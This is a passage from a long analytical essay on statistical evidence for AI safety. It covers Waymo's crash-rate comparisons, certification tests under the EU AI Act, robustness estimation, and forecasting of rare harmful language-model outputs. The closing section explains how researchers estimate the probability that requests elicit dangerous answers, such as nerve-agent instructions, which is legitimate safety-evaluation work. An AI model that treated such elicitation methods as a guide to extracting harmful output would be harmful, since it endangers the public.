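Waymo also adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do 20% of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.8. For a taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving in the centre, a fairer benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 2, or 4.8, because it uses the fleet's own operational profile. If the fleet has 2.8 crashes per million miles, its rate is the same as the unadjusted human average but 42% below the adjusted benchmark.

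The adjustment doesn't account for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the benchmark is too low if taxis do more of their driving then than other cars do, and too high if they do less.

Waymo raises the human injury figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes drivers don't report to the police. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction from 82% to about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbags or serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage slightly.

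### Independent checks

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, took a different approach to unreported crashes in *Rise of the machines*. Until June 2025, companies had to report even tiny bumps involving driverless cars to the federal government. The researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

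On this measure, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. They ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into the back of them 40% less often. The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's figure of 82%, but it also covers crashes without injuries. The United States has no national requirement to report mileage, so the study relies on Waymo's own figures and has no crash rates for companies that don't publish theirs.

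Insurance claims give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human-driven cars. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human-driven cars explains very little of the difference.

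A more serious complication is that driverless cars are often empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52% of crashes in driverless operation involved an empty car. An empty car has no occupants to injure, so the injury count is lower even if the driving is no better. Jang compared crashes above a minimum severity.

| Vehicle | Share of crashes with an injury |
|---|---|
| Driverless, empty | 14% |
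| Driverless, occupied | 44% |
| Driverless, all | 28% |
| Human-driven | 66% |

Comparing only occupied cars shrinks the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles by about 42%. If all of Waymo's crashes had led to injuries as often as those of occupied cars in Jang's data, Waymo would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, and its reduction in injury crashes would be 72% instead of 82%. This estimate is rough because Jang's data include other companies, and trips with passengers may differ from trips without them.

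Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen just as much. Empty cars probably explain part of the reduction in injuries, but they can't explain most of it.

### Severity and frequency

A crash rate that counts every collision equally gives a scratched bumper the same weight as a death. In 41% of the collisions with other vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour, so a total that includes them largely reflects minor damage.

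Towing can also be a misleading measure of severity, because companies tow a driverless car when it can't resume driving by itself, even if the damage is slight. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed towing and 159 in which the other vehicle did, although the driverless car was usually the one standing still.

The rate of common, minor failures is also not enough to estimate the rate of severe ones. Suppose 1 in 300 injury crashes is fatal with human drivers and 1 in 50 with a driverless fleet (both shares are invented). At the injury rates above, the fleet would have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but slightly more fatal crashes (1.34 per 100 million miles, compared with 1.26).

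So far, Waymo's data suggest the opposite. About 2% of its injury crashes were serious, compared with about 6% in the human benchmark. Waymo also argues that its cars avoid or reduce the main causes of fatal crashes, such as speeding, drink and distraction. This makes a lower death rate likely, but software can fail in ways that human drivers rarely do. Teoh and colleagues mention a car from the company Cruise that dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. This counts as one crash in a crash rate, even though the car's behaviour after the impact probably made it much worse for the pedestrian.

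Weighting each crash by the harm it does, as with the fire alarm, would give a total as uncertain as the death rate. Setting a separate limit for each level of severity shows which levels the evidence doesn't yet cover.

Waymo says it has still not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, which it reports only together with serious injuries. Even if nobody had died in its 271.3 million miles, the fleet would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and the comparison is crude because their figure covers all American roads. At its pace in the first half of 2026, the fleet would reach 580 million miles around the end of 2027. That should be enough to detect a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers, if the human rate on its streets is similar to the national one.

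### A whole service on its own roads

The crash record measures the whole service, including the software, sensors, maintenance, choice of streets and the staff who advise cars remotely in unusual situations. It doesn't show the true error of the network that detects pedestrians. That network might miss someone in many images without a crash, because the car detects the person in a later image or with a different sensor, or because the person steps aside. Another manufacturer that installed the same network in a different car could not expect the same crash rate.

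The record also covers a limited range of roads and weather. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had reservations because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo leaves motorways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them, and the five cities in its data get hardly any snow.

Even within this domain, the improvement varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, whereas human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, whereas human drivers would have had 169. For head-on crashes in which an airbag deployed, the figures were 9 and 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A city with many intersections would probably benefit more than one with few, even if the average human crash rate were the same in both.

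### New software and new cities

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because each release alone has too few for a precise comparison. This is reasonable for measuring the effect of the service so far, but the total can hide a bad release. Suppose the newest version had driven the last 10 million miles and caused serious crashes at twice the human rate. It would have added about four crashes to the count of three, and the overall reduction would still be 88%.

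The fleet is now large enough to detect some problems of this kind quickly. Human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so about 14 million miles without such a crash would support the claim that a release is no worse than human drivers. If every car used the same release, the fleet would drive that far in less than four weeks. The same evidence for deaths would take about 16 months, and the company would probably have changed the software again by then.

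Past successful updates are some evidence that the next one will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded in all n previous projects. An assessor who initially knows nothing about the method's success rate should put the probability of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 30 good releases, the probability that the next will be good is 31/32, or about 97%. The 3% chance of a faulty release matters because the fault can reach the whole fleet at once, whereas a human driver's bad habits affect one car. The formula assumes that the releases are comparable, and a major redesign may not be comparable to earlier releases.

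Waymo therefore relies on a separate assessment before each release. It tests the new configuration against acceptance criteria and argues in a safety case that the configuration is safe. The crash record is then a check on whether this process works.

A new city raises the same problem. Waymo (2026) first included Atlanta in its comparison in June 2026, and the latest figures show 100% fewer serious crashes there than human drivers would have had. But the cars had driven only 8.6 million miles there, over which human drivers would have had about 1.9 serious crashes. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none over that distance. The evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles, where human drivers would have had about 10 over the distance Waymo's cars drove. For less severe injuries, Waymo's record is clearly better than the human one even in Atlanta.

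The miles from other cities are still relevant to Atlanta, because the cars and much of the traffic are similar. They are less relevant to Denver, where it snows. Waymo announced in July 2026 that it would soon start driving there without a specialist in the car. The company is also testing its system on a new vehicle, the Hyundai IONIQ 5. Crash statistics can't show how much of the old record applies to a new combination of city, car and software, so engineers have to judge that.

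### Combining miles with prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses nothing known about a car except its mileage and its failures. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who had revisited the problem called this unrealistic, because nobody would develop such a vehicle without first taking many precautions. The researcher asked instead how much driving adds to the confidence engineers already have.

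Engineers can use Bayesian statistics to work out how much failure-free driving is enough, but this normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and few engineers could defend one. Conservative Bayesian inference needs only a partial statement, such as "we are 90% confident that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate". It then assumes the least favourable distribution that fits the statement. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) proposes this method for systems with learned components.

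Suppose engineers have confidence θ that a fleet's death rate is at most ε, and want to show that it is no higher than the human rate H. The fleet then drives n miles without a death.

1. If the engineers are right about ε, the least favourable case is a rate of exactly ε. Any lower rate would fit a death-free record better and so make the engineers' belief look stronger.
2. If they are wrong, the least favourable case is a rate just above H. This is the unacceptable rate most likely to produce a record without deaths.
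3. The probability of driving n miles without a death is e^(−nε) in the first case and e^(−nH) in the second.
4. By Bayes' rule, the confidence that the rate is no higher than H is then at least

θe^(−nε) / (θe^(−nε) + (1 − θ)e^(−nH)).

With H = 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ε = H/10 and θ = 90%, e^(−nε) is 0.92 and e^(−nH) is 0.44 after 76 million failure-free miles. The confidence is then 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.044), or 95%.

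| Prior confidence that the death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate | Death-free miles for 95% confidence that it is no higher than the human rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |
| 94% | 20 million |

The method can greatly reduce the mileage needed, but only if the engineers were already confident. A short test hardly changes their confidence. By 2015, Google's test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles, and driving that far without a death would raise a prior confidence of 90% only to 90.1%.

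The method is also very sensitive to a single death. The engineers' statement allows the rate to be zero, and a fleet with a rate of zero could not kill anyone. In the least favourable distribution, one death therefore rules out the whole 90%, and the guaranteed confidence drops to zero. To avoid this, the engineers must also state a lowest plausible rate. If they choose a hundredth of the human rate and the fleet drives 300 million miles, their confidence would be 99.4% without a death and 70% with one, even though human drivers would average more than three deaths over that distance.

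The result is conservative only if the stated belief is justified. If the engineers should have been 50% confident instead of 90%, 76 million miles would support a confidence of only 68%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on checks made while building the network, such as formal verification of its robustness. But there is no established way to convert the result of a robustness test into a level of confidence in a death rate, and this step seems the hardest to defend.

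The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its environment changes. Zhao and colleagues identify this as an open problem and mention extensions for changing failure rates and conditions. Engineers could use an old version's record as the prior for a new one, but they would have to reduce their confidence to allow for the change, and again nobody can calculate by how much.

### Testing dangerous situations more often

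Importance sampling reduces the mileage by making dangerous situations more common in testing than on the road. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x on the road, and Q(x) its probability in the test. Each crash in the test then counts as P(x)/Q(x) crashes instead of one. On average, this gives the correct rate, because

Σ Q(x) × w(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ w(x) P(x),

where w(x) is 1 if the car crashes in situation x and 0 if it does not. The right-hand side is the failure probability.

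Suppose that another car suddenly cuts in once in 100,000 miles, and that the driverless car crashes in 1 of 100 such cases and never otherwise. The crash rate is then 1 in 10 million miles. To estimate it to within 20%, testers need to see about 96 crashes, which would take 960 million miles on the road. In a simulator, they can make a car cut in on every second mile and see about 96 crashes in 19,200 miles. Because cut-ins are 50,000 times as frequent in the simulator as on the road, each simulated crash counts as 1/50,000 of a crash. The estimate is therefore 96 / 50,000 / 19,200, or 1 crash in 10 million miles.

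The method can fail in several ways, and the results may give no sign of it.

- **The road probability is wrong.** If cars really cut in once in 20,000 miles, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. More simulation makes the estimate more precise, but not more accurate.
- **A situation is missing.** Suppose an overturned lorry blocks the road once in 10 million miles, and the car hits it half the time. This raises the true rate by half, to 1.5 in 10 million. If the simulator has no overturned lorries, the estimate stays at 1 in 10 million.
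- **A dangerous situation is too rare in the test.** Suppose the simulator includes the lorry, but only once in a million test miles. About 99% of teams that drive 19,200 simulated miles will see no lorry crash, and their estimates will be too low. The other 1% will see one, which counts as 0.1 crashes and pushes the estimate to about 50 in 10 million. The average over all teams is correct, but almost no individual team gets a useful answer.
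- **The simulated car or traffic behaves unrealistically.** If the car crashes in 1 of 30 real cut-ins instead of 1 of 100, the estimate is too low by a factor of more than three, and no choice of weights can correct it.

The last problem is that any simulation, with or without importance sampling, misses failures whose causes it does not simulate. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated tests of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, which gave a rate of 4.2 crashes per 1,000 miles. The simulator supplied the planning software with the exact positions of surrounding objects and the state of the traffic lights. The estimate therefore leaves out every crash that starts with a perception error, which is a large omission for a system that depends on learned perception.

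Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested the same system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. They reported 3.0 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. At that rate, about 32,000 ordinary simulated miles would be enough to estimate the crash rate to within 20%. Importance sampling becomes necessary only for much safer drivers, and the simulator then also has to be accurate about much rarer events.

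Choosing test situations from human crashes creates a similar gap. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of the vehicles involved. The simulated car avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had caused them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging evidence about the situations in which human drivers have fatal crashes. But the sample leaves out situations that human drivers handle easily and software does not, because those don't lead to fatal crashes when people are driving.

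Littlewood and Strigini anticipated this shift in 2011. Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the amount of testing mattered less, and the main doubts were about the test equipment and the program that decides whether each response was correct. A company with a large fleet can resolve part of the doubt about its simulator by using it to predict the fleet's common crashes and comparing the prediction with the real count. If the simulator predicted 30 front-to-rear injury crashes and the fleet had 88, there would be little reason to trust the simulator's predictions about deaths.

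## Certificates based on random samples

Few companies have Waymo's mileage, and few outside aviation have a regulator that publishes safety objectives. A company that sells software for scoring exams or sorting job applications in the European Union will instead have to satisfy the Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers many industries and sets no maximum failure rate.

Two groups have proposed certificates based on random samples. The inspection company TÜV Austria tests a system on new examples from its intended use to estimate its true error there. Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, would measure how often small disturbances turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A system could pass this second test and still get many new inputs wrong.

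### What the AI Act requires

The Act puts its strictest requirements for permitted systems on "high-risk" uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists examples including exam scoring, CV sorting, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery. *Article 15* requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life. Their instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it.

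Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, providers must also test each system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Neither provision contains a number, and the introductory text in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74* says only that the appropriate level depends on the intended purpose and the state of the art. The Act therefore requires a limit like p* without specifying how high it should be or how confident the tester must be that the system meets it.

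A 2026 amendment postponed these requirements until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as exam scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Raposo (*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, 2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and argues that the amendment mainly provided more time.

One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. A system that conforms to such a standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management.

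Work on accuracy is at an early stage. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry by the German standards body DIN, lists a project on accuracy and robustness that began in May 2025. DIN's later entry, *AI trustworthiness framework – Part 4: Accuracy*, lists a separate accuracy project that began in August 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so the draft probably won't set a failure rate for exam scoring or surgery.

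### A domain, a minimum and a new sample

While legislators were negotiating the Act, Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) objected in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the draft required extensive documentation but no testable level of quality. They compare a learned model to a knife that its makers tested on apples, broccoli and ripe watermelons, but that fails on one variety of apple. Nobody can predict such failures from the training process, so they want developers to measure performance on random samples, as drug companies do in clinical trials. Doms works for TÜV Austria, which sells assessments of this kind, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on that.

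Their proposal has three elements, which TÜV Austria built into its audit catalogue. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue.

The first is a definition of the operating domain that is precise enough to sample from. It describes the intended use, the technical requirements for inputs and the procedure for drawing samples. The sampling procedure fixes the operational profile. In the catalogue's example, a system checks metal parts for scratches, and 80% of the parts are blue and 20% red. A system that gets every blue part right and every red part wrong scores 80% if auditors pick parts at random from production, but 50% if they pick equal numbers of each colour.

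The second element is a set of minimum performance requirements from a risk analysis. Nessler and colleagues argue that analysts in conventional engineering take the likelihood of a fault as given, but with a learned model they can set a maximum acceptable likelihood for each harmful error and use it as a training target. Pai did this for the runway sign detector.

The third is a statistical test on new, independent samples. Nessler and colleagues reject fixed test sets for certification because information about them would eventually reach the developers. They also require testers to draw the samples after training. This is stricter than necessary, since a locked-away part of the original data would also work. However, a sample drawn later can reveal that conditions have changed since the developers collected their data.

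### Why 94 out of 100 fails

Schweighofer and colleagues give an example in which a system must be at least 90% accurate. The system gets 94 of 100 test samples right. If its true accuracy were only 90%, it would still do at least this well 11.7% of the time. The auditors accept a risk of at most 5%, so the system fails. A system that gets 188 of 200 right has the same measured accuracy, but the corresponding probability is 3.2%, so it passes.

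Confidence limits lead to the same decisions. With 95% confidence, the true accuracy is above 88.5% in the first case, which is too low, and above 90.4% in the second.

A failed test doesn't show that the system is inadequate. The following table shows how often a system with a true accuracy of 94% would pass under the same rule.

| Test samples | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 90% | Chance of passing if true accuracy is 94% |
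|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2.4% | 28% |
| 200 | 12 | 3.2% | 58% |
| 400 | 29 | 3.6% | 87% |

A small test therefore mostly harms the developer of a good system, which gives developers a reason to pay for a larger test. Small tests also make separate requirements for small groups hard to meet. A random sample of 200 metal parts contains about 40 red ones, and the system would have to get all 40 right to show an accuracy above 90% on red parts.

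When a system must meet several minimums, the catalogue calls for limiting the total risk of error, for example with the union bound. This is stricter than necessary if the system must pass every test to be certified. A system that falls short on red parts can then be certified only if it passes the red-parts test by luck, and the risk of that is already at most 5%. The correction is necessary when a company submits one retrained model after another until one passes.

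### What the auditors find

TÜV Austria has audited systems already in use, and Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes. Several of these mistakes inflate test results or involve applying them to the wrong population.

| Mistake | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Images from one video are in both the training and test data | The test contains near-copies of training images |
| The team selects or rescales features before it splits the data | Information from the test data influences training |
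| The data come from German-speaking countries, but the product is for all of Europe | The result doesn't cover most of the intended users |
| Image filters imitate an operating condition | Nobody has tested the system in the real condition |
| The team reports only overall accuracy | A low rate of dangerous errors can't be distinguished from a high one |

The first mistake also occurs in published research. A well-known pneumonia detector was developed using a random split of 112,120 chest X-rays from only 30,805 patients. Many patients therefore had images in both the training and test sets, so the network could use features of the individual patient instead of signs of disease. Measured performance fell after the split was corrected.

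A sample that auditors draw themselves from new patients will expose this kind of leak without anyone having to find the cause. It won't expose a badly chosen domain, because auditors who follow a definition that covers only Austria will get a valid result for Austria. The definition is also written in ordinary language, so two people may read it differently, and Schweighofer and colleagues rely on how an "average informed user" would understand it.

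The certificate has no official status under the AI Act. Schweighofer and colleagues expect their approach to meet the coming standards, but it is not part of an accredited scheme or of the assessment the Act requires.

### Who sets the acceptable failure rate?

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority, rather than the developer, set the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of input disturbances that the system must withstand. The developer then uses two statistical tools to show that the system's failure probability is below that limit. Levy and Perl compare the authority's task to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some accidents in return for mobility.

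TÜV Austria leaves more to the company, which derives its minimums from the business case, the law and a risk analysis that the auditors examine. This arrangement is weak because the company has an interest in choosing minimums its product already meets. An authority has less reason to do so, but it would need to set a number for every use, and Levy and Perl concede that some uses have neither a public consensus nor an accident record on which to base one.

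An acceptable error rate is hard to choose even for a simple case. Suppose exam software gives the wrong grade to 1% of 100,000 pupils. Whether 1,000 wrong grades are acceptable depends on how many mistakes human examiners make, how many of the errors turn a pass into a fail, and whether pupils can appeal. It might be sensible to follow aviation, where the authority sets a limit on harm and the developer works out how much error the model can make within that limit.

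In Europe, the committees that write the harmonised standards could make part of this choice. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called on the Commission to make the committees' work more open. Levy and Perl think standards bodies should turn agreed limits into enforceable rules, but only after a public debate about the limits.

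### How RoMA and gRoMA work

The second stage uses RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), a four-step method that needs a network's answers and confidence scores but not its internal weights. An outside auditor could therefore apply it to a company's secret model.

1. Take an image and make many copies with small random disturbances, all within the permitted range.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence score that it gives to any wrong answer.
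3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula, the Box–Cox transformation, and check again.
4. Use the mean and spread of the scores to calculate how often a wrong answer's score would cross the threshold for failure.

The second tool, gRoMA, extends RoMA to a whole category, such as images with a pedestrian. It draws a random sample of images from the category, applies RoMA to those the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling error.

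The third step allows RoMA to estimate failure rates far below any it has observed. In an invented example, the scores of 1,000 disturbed copies have a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the threshold is 0.50. The threshold is six standard deviations above the mean, a level that a normal distribution exceeds about once in a billion draws. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 copies without a failure would support only a rate below 3 in 1,000. RoMA's estimate is about 3 million times lower only because it assumes that the scores still follow a normal distribution far outside the data.

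That assumption is hard to check when failures are rare. If 1 in 100,000 disturbances triggers a confident wrong answer, there is a 99% chance that 1,000 randomly disturbed copies include none of them. The scores can then look normal even though the true failure rate is 10,000 times the estimate. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that an unsafe system could be certified as a result.

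They support the method with earlier comparisons that Levy co-wrote. On small collision-avoidance networks, where a formal method can calculate the exact rate, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of that rate and took under 16 minutes, while the formal method took hours. In a test with typing errors in text, the scores often failed the normality check, yet RoMA estimated robustness at 94.44% and 93.94% when the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. This accuracy is good enough to check a limit of 10%, but not a limit of one in a billion, because an error of 0.1 percentage points is a million times that limit.

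If the scores are not normal even after rescaling, the formal guarantee no longer holds. Levy and Perl then suggest either counting exhaustively, which is infeasible for large networks, or narrowing the range of disturbances and stating clearly what the certificate leaves out. Narrowing the range weakens the separation between the two stages. The authority chose the range because those disturbances occur in use, and they will still occur even if the tool can't handle them.

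### The braking system

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a camera-based emergency braking system. They adopt aviation's limit of one failure in a billion operating hours and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They weight each disturbance by how often it occurs, as was done for the cells in the underwater vehicle's calculation. The developer then runs gRoMA on correctly classified images of pedestrians and gets a certificate if the upper bound is below the limit.

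They call this a structured proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for a braking system. It shows the order of the steps, but not that any network could complete them. Two calculations suggest that no network could at this limit.

First, the limit is per hour, whereas gRoMA estimates a rate per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if every wrong answer counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 1 in 100 trillion. A real car would probably fail to brake only after several misses, which would allow a higher rate per image. But calculating that rate requires an assumption about how misses cluster, and that assumption was the weak point of Pai's derivation.

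Levy and Perl say that developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to work out in advance how many samples they need to limit the failure rate to one in a billion at 99% confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if the average estimated failure rate is practically zero. Testing a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The reasoning behind the zero-failure rule gives a tighter limit, but it would still require about 4.6 billion images, each with its own set of disturbed copies. Neither method corrects errors in RoMA's estimates for the individual images.

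### Correct answers only

Levy and Perl describe gRoMA's result as an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, but the method measures failures only around images that the network already classifies correctly. Even unlimited samples would not fix this more basic problem.

Suppose engineers collect 1,000 new photographs of pedestrians and the network misses 100 of them. gRoMA excludes those 100 and disturbs the other 900. If one disturbance in a million changes a correct answer, the estimated failure rate is one in a million, even though the network's error on new photographs of pedestrians is about 10%. A limit on the failure rate does not limit the error, because a network can consistently miss people in dark clothing while consistently detecting everyone else. A network that confidently reported a pedestrian in every image would also do extremely well, because the test for this category,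 like Pai's requirements, does not cover false alarms.

The estimate is still useful as a measure of robustness. Article 15 requires both accuracy and robustness, and a test on clean photographs gives little information about how a scratched lens affects the system. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, try to connect the Act's terms with those used in machine learning research, so that future standards and benchmarks can measure what the law requires. The TÜV Austria catalogue sensibly puts the test of accuracy on new samples before the assessment of robustness.

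Levy and Perl state several other limits. Their certificate doesn't cover deliberate attacks, fairness or inputs outside the agreed range, and it lapses if conditions change materially. The tools are academic methods that industry has not yet adopted. The authority may also choose a range of disturbances that doesn't match the real hazards, in which case the certificate would be valid but irrelevant.

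### Evidence about design and process

The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) starts from the hazards of the whole system. In *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) explain how developers use it to build a safety case in six stages. In the first two, developers define the component's role and translate the system's safety requirements into requirements for the model. The next three cover data, training and verification on unseen inputs. In the last stage, developers check that the component still meets the requirements once it is part of the system.

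Paterson and colleagues distinguish between claiming that a component is safe and claiming that it is reliable, because the same error can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. In their example, a car on a motorway detects a sign that applies only to vehicles taking the exit. If the car's network identifies the sign correctly but gets its position wrong, the car could stop abruptly on the main carriageway. A test that counts only wrong labels would record no failure. Someone has to analyse how the car uses the detection before anyone can decide what the test should count.

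Process evidence is also necessary to interpret the sample. A score of 188 out of 200 supports a claim about accuracy only if the samples were new, independent and typical of use. An assessor can't confirm this from the score, but can from records of where the data came from and who had access to them. When the permitted error rate is too low to test directly, evidence about the design may be most of what an assessor has.

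The opposite danger is that well-organised documents replace measurement, as Nessler and colleagues feared would happen under the AI Act. As with ordinary aircraft software, following a good process doesn't establish a failure rate. Paterson and colleagues also warn that reusing a standard argument in an unsuitable setting can be dangerous. AMLAS therefore can't replace a test on new samples, and its verification stage relies on evidence from such tests.

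In practice the two approaches overlap. Nessler and colleagues put statistical testing first, but only one of the 13 sections of functional requirements in the TÜV Austria catalogue is mainly about measuring performance on held-out data. Most of the others cover matters such as data collection, model development, monitoring and what happens when the system fails. Paterson and colleagues designed AMLAS mainly for components such as image classifiers, not for large language models.

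## Language models: from test scores to a billion users

A large language model accepts any text and continues it, so the same model may draft a contract for one person, explain a rash to another and repair a program for a third. Its developers can't describe its operating domain as they could for an exam predictor or a runway sign detector. The criterion still makes sense, because some share of the model's responses will be wrong and somebody can set a limit on that share. But it is much harder to determine which responses are wrong and which inputs the share should be measured on.

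### What counts as a correct answer

A request for a summary has thousands of good answers, too many to list, so a person or another program has to judge each response, often against a list of requirements called a rubric. The measured error rate therefore depends partly on the judge's standards. If two careful judges disagree about 5% of responses, they may also disagree about whether the model fails in fewer than 1% of cases, and testing more requests won't settle it. A limit of one failure in a million responses makes sense only for narrowly defined failures that judges rarely dispute, such as giving usable instructions for making a nerve agent.

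The newest models' errors are also harder to describe. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or invented facts. A rubric that lists simple errors would miss these weaknesses.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can get a good response today and a bad one tomorrow. The score w(x), which was 0 or 1 for a classifier, becomes a probability e(x) between 0 and 1, and

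failure probability = Σ e(x) P(x), summed over all requests x.

One good response therefore doesn't show that the model handles a request reliably.

The frequencies P(x) are no easier to specify, because they depend partly on the model. In a conversation, each new input includes the model's earlier responses. People also try harder tasks once a model can do the easy ones, and attackers change their wording when a model refuses. A developer who tests a new model on last month's requests measures how it handles what people asked the old one. Even if the model stays the same, the error rate can differ greatly between users, as Zhao's example of two mixtures of reading questions showed.

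### Three million tests and 1,200 failures a week

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If each sent one request a week and the model responded dangerously to one request in a million, it would give about 1,200 dangerous responses a week. By the zero-failure rule, showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes about 3 million independent tests without a failure.

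Computers can generate 3 million responses fairly easily, but judging them at one minute each would take a person 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. An automatic judge is faster but makes mistakes. If it overlooks half of the dangerous responses, the developer needs 6 million tests. If it also raises a false alarm for one harmless response in 1,000, people have to check about 6,000 alarms.

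A developer who wanted fewer than one such failure a week would need a failure rate below 1 in 1.2 billion. To get direct evidence of that rate, the developer would have to run 3.6 billion tests without a failure, which is as many requests as all the users in this example send in three weeks.

Actual test sets are far smaller. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the typical size at hundreds to thousands of requests, while models in use process billions a day. A thousand tests without a failure support only the conclusion that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000, so there could still be up to 3.6 million failures a week in the example.

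### Forecasting a failure before it happens

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, try to learn more from a small test by measuring how likely each request is to cause a failure. They call this the request's elicitation probability, e(x). A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a 1 in 10,000 chance of answering it.

1. Estimate the elicitation probability of each test request. For one specific harmful sentence, the model's own word probabilities give it directly. Otherwise, testers sample many responses and count.
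2. Convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each one against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to the share that matters in use, such as one request in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of floods and other record events. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution resembles one of three standard forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, which makes the line approximately straight.

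An invented example uses two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability p of at least 2 in a billion, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least 45 in a million. At these two thresholds, −ln p is about 20 and 10. On the fitted line, −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in the number of requests.

| Rarity of the request | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
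|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 45 in a million |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.5 | 8% |
| 1 in a million (forecast) | 1.25 | 29% |

The test would almost certainly show no failure, yet a million user requests are forecast to include one that produces a failure nearly a third of the time. The forecast is sensitive to the highest few scores. If −ln p for the top 1 in 1,000 were 12 instead of 10, the forecast for 1 in 100,000 would drop from 8% to 1.3%.

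The total risk of failure can also be high when no single request is likely to cause one. If a million requests each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this pattern in their data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

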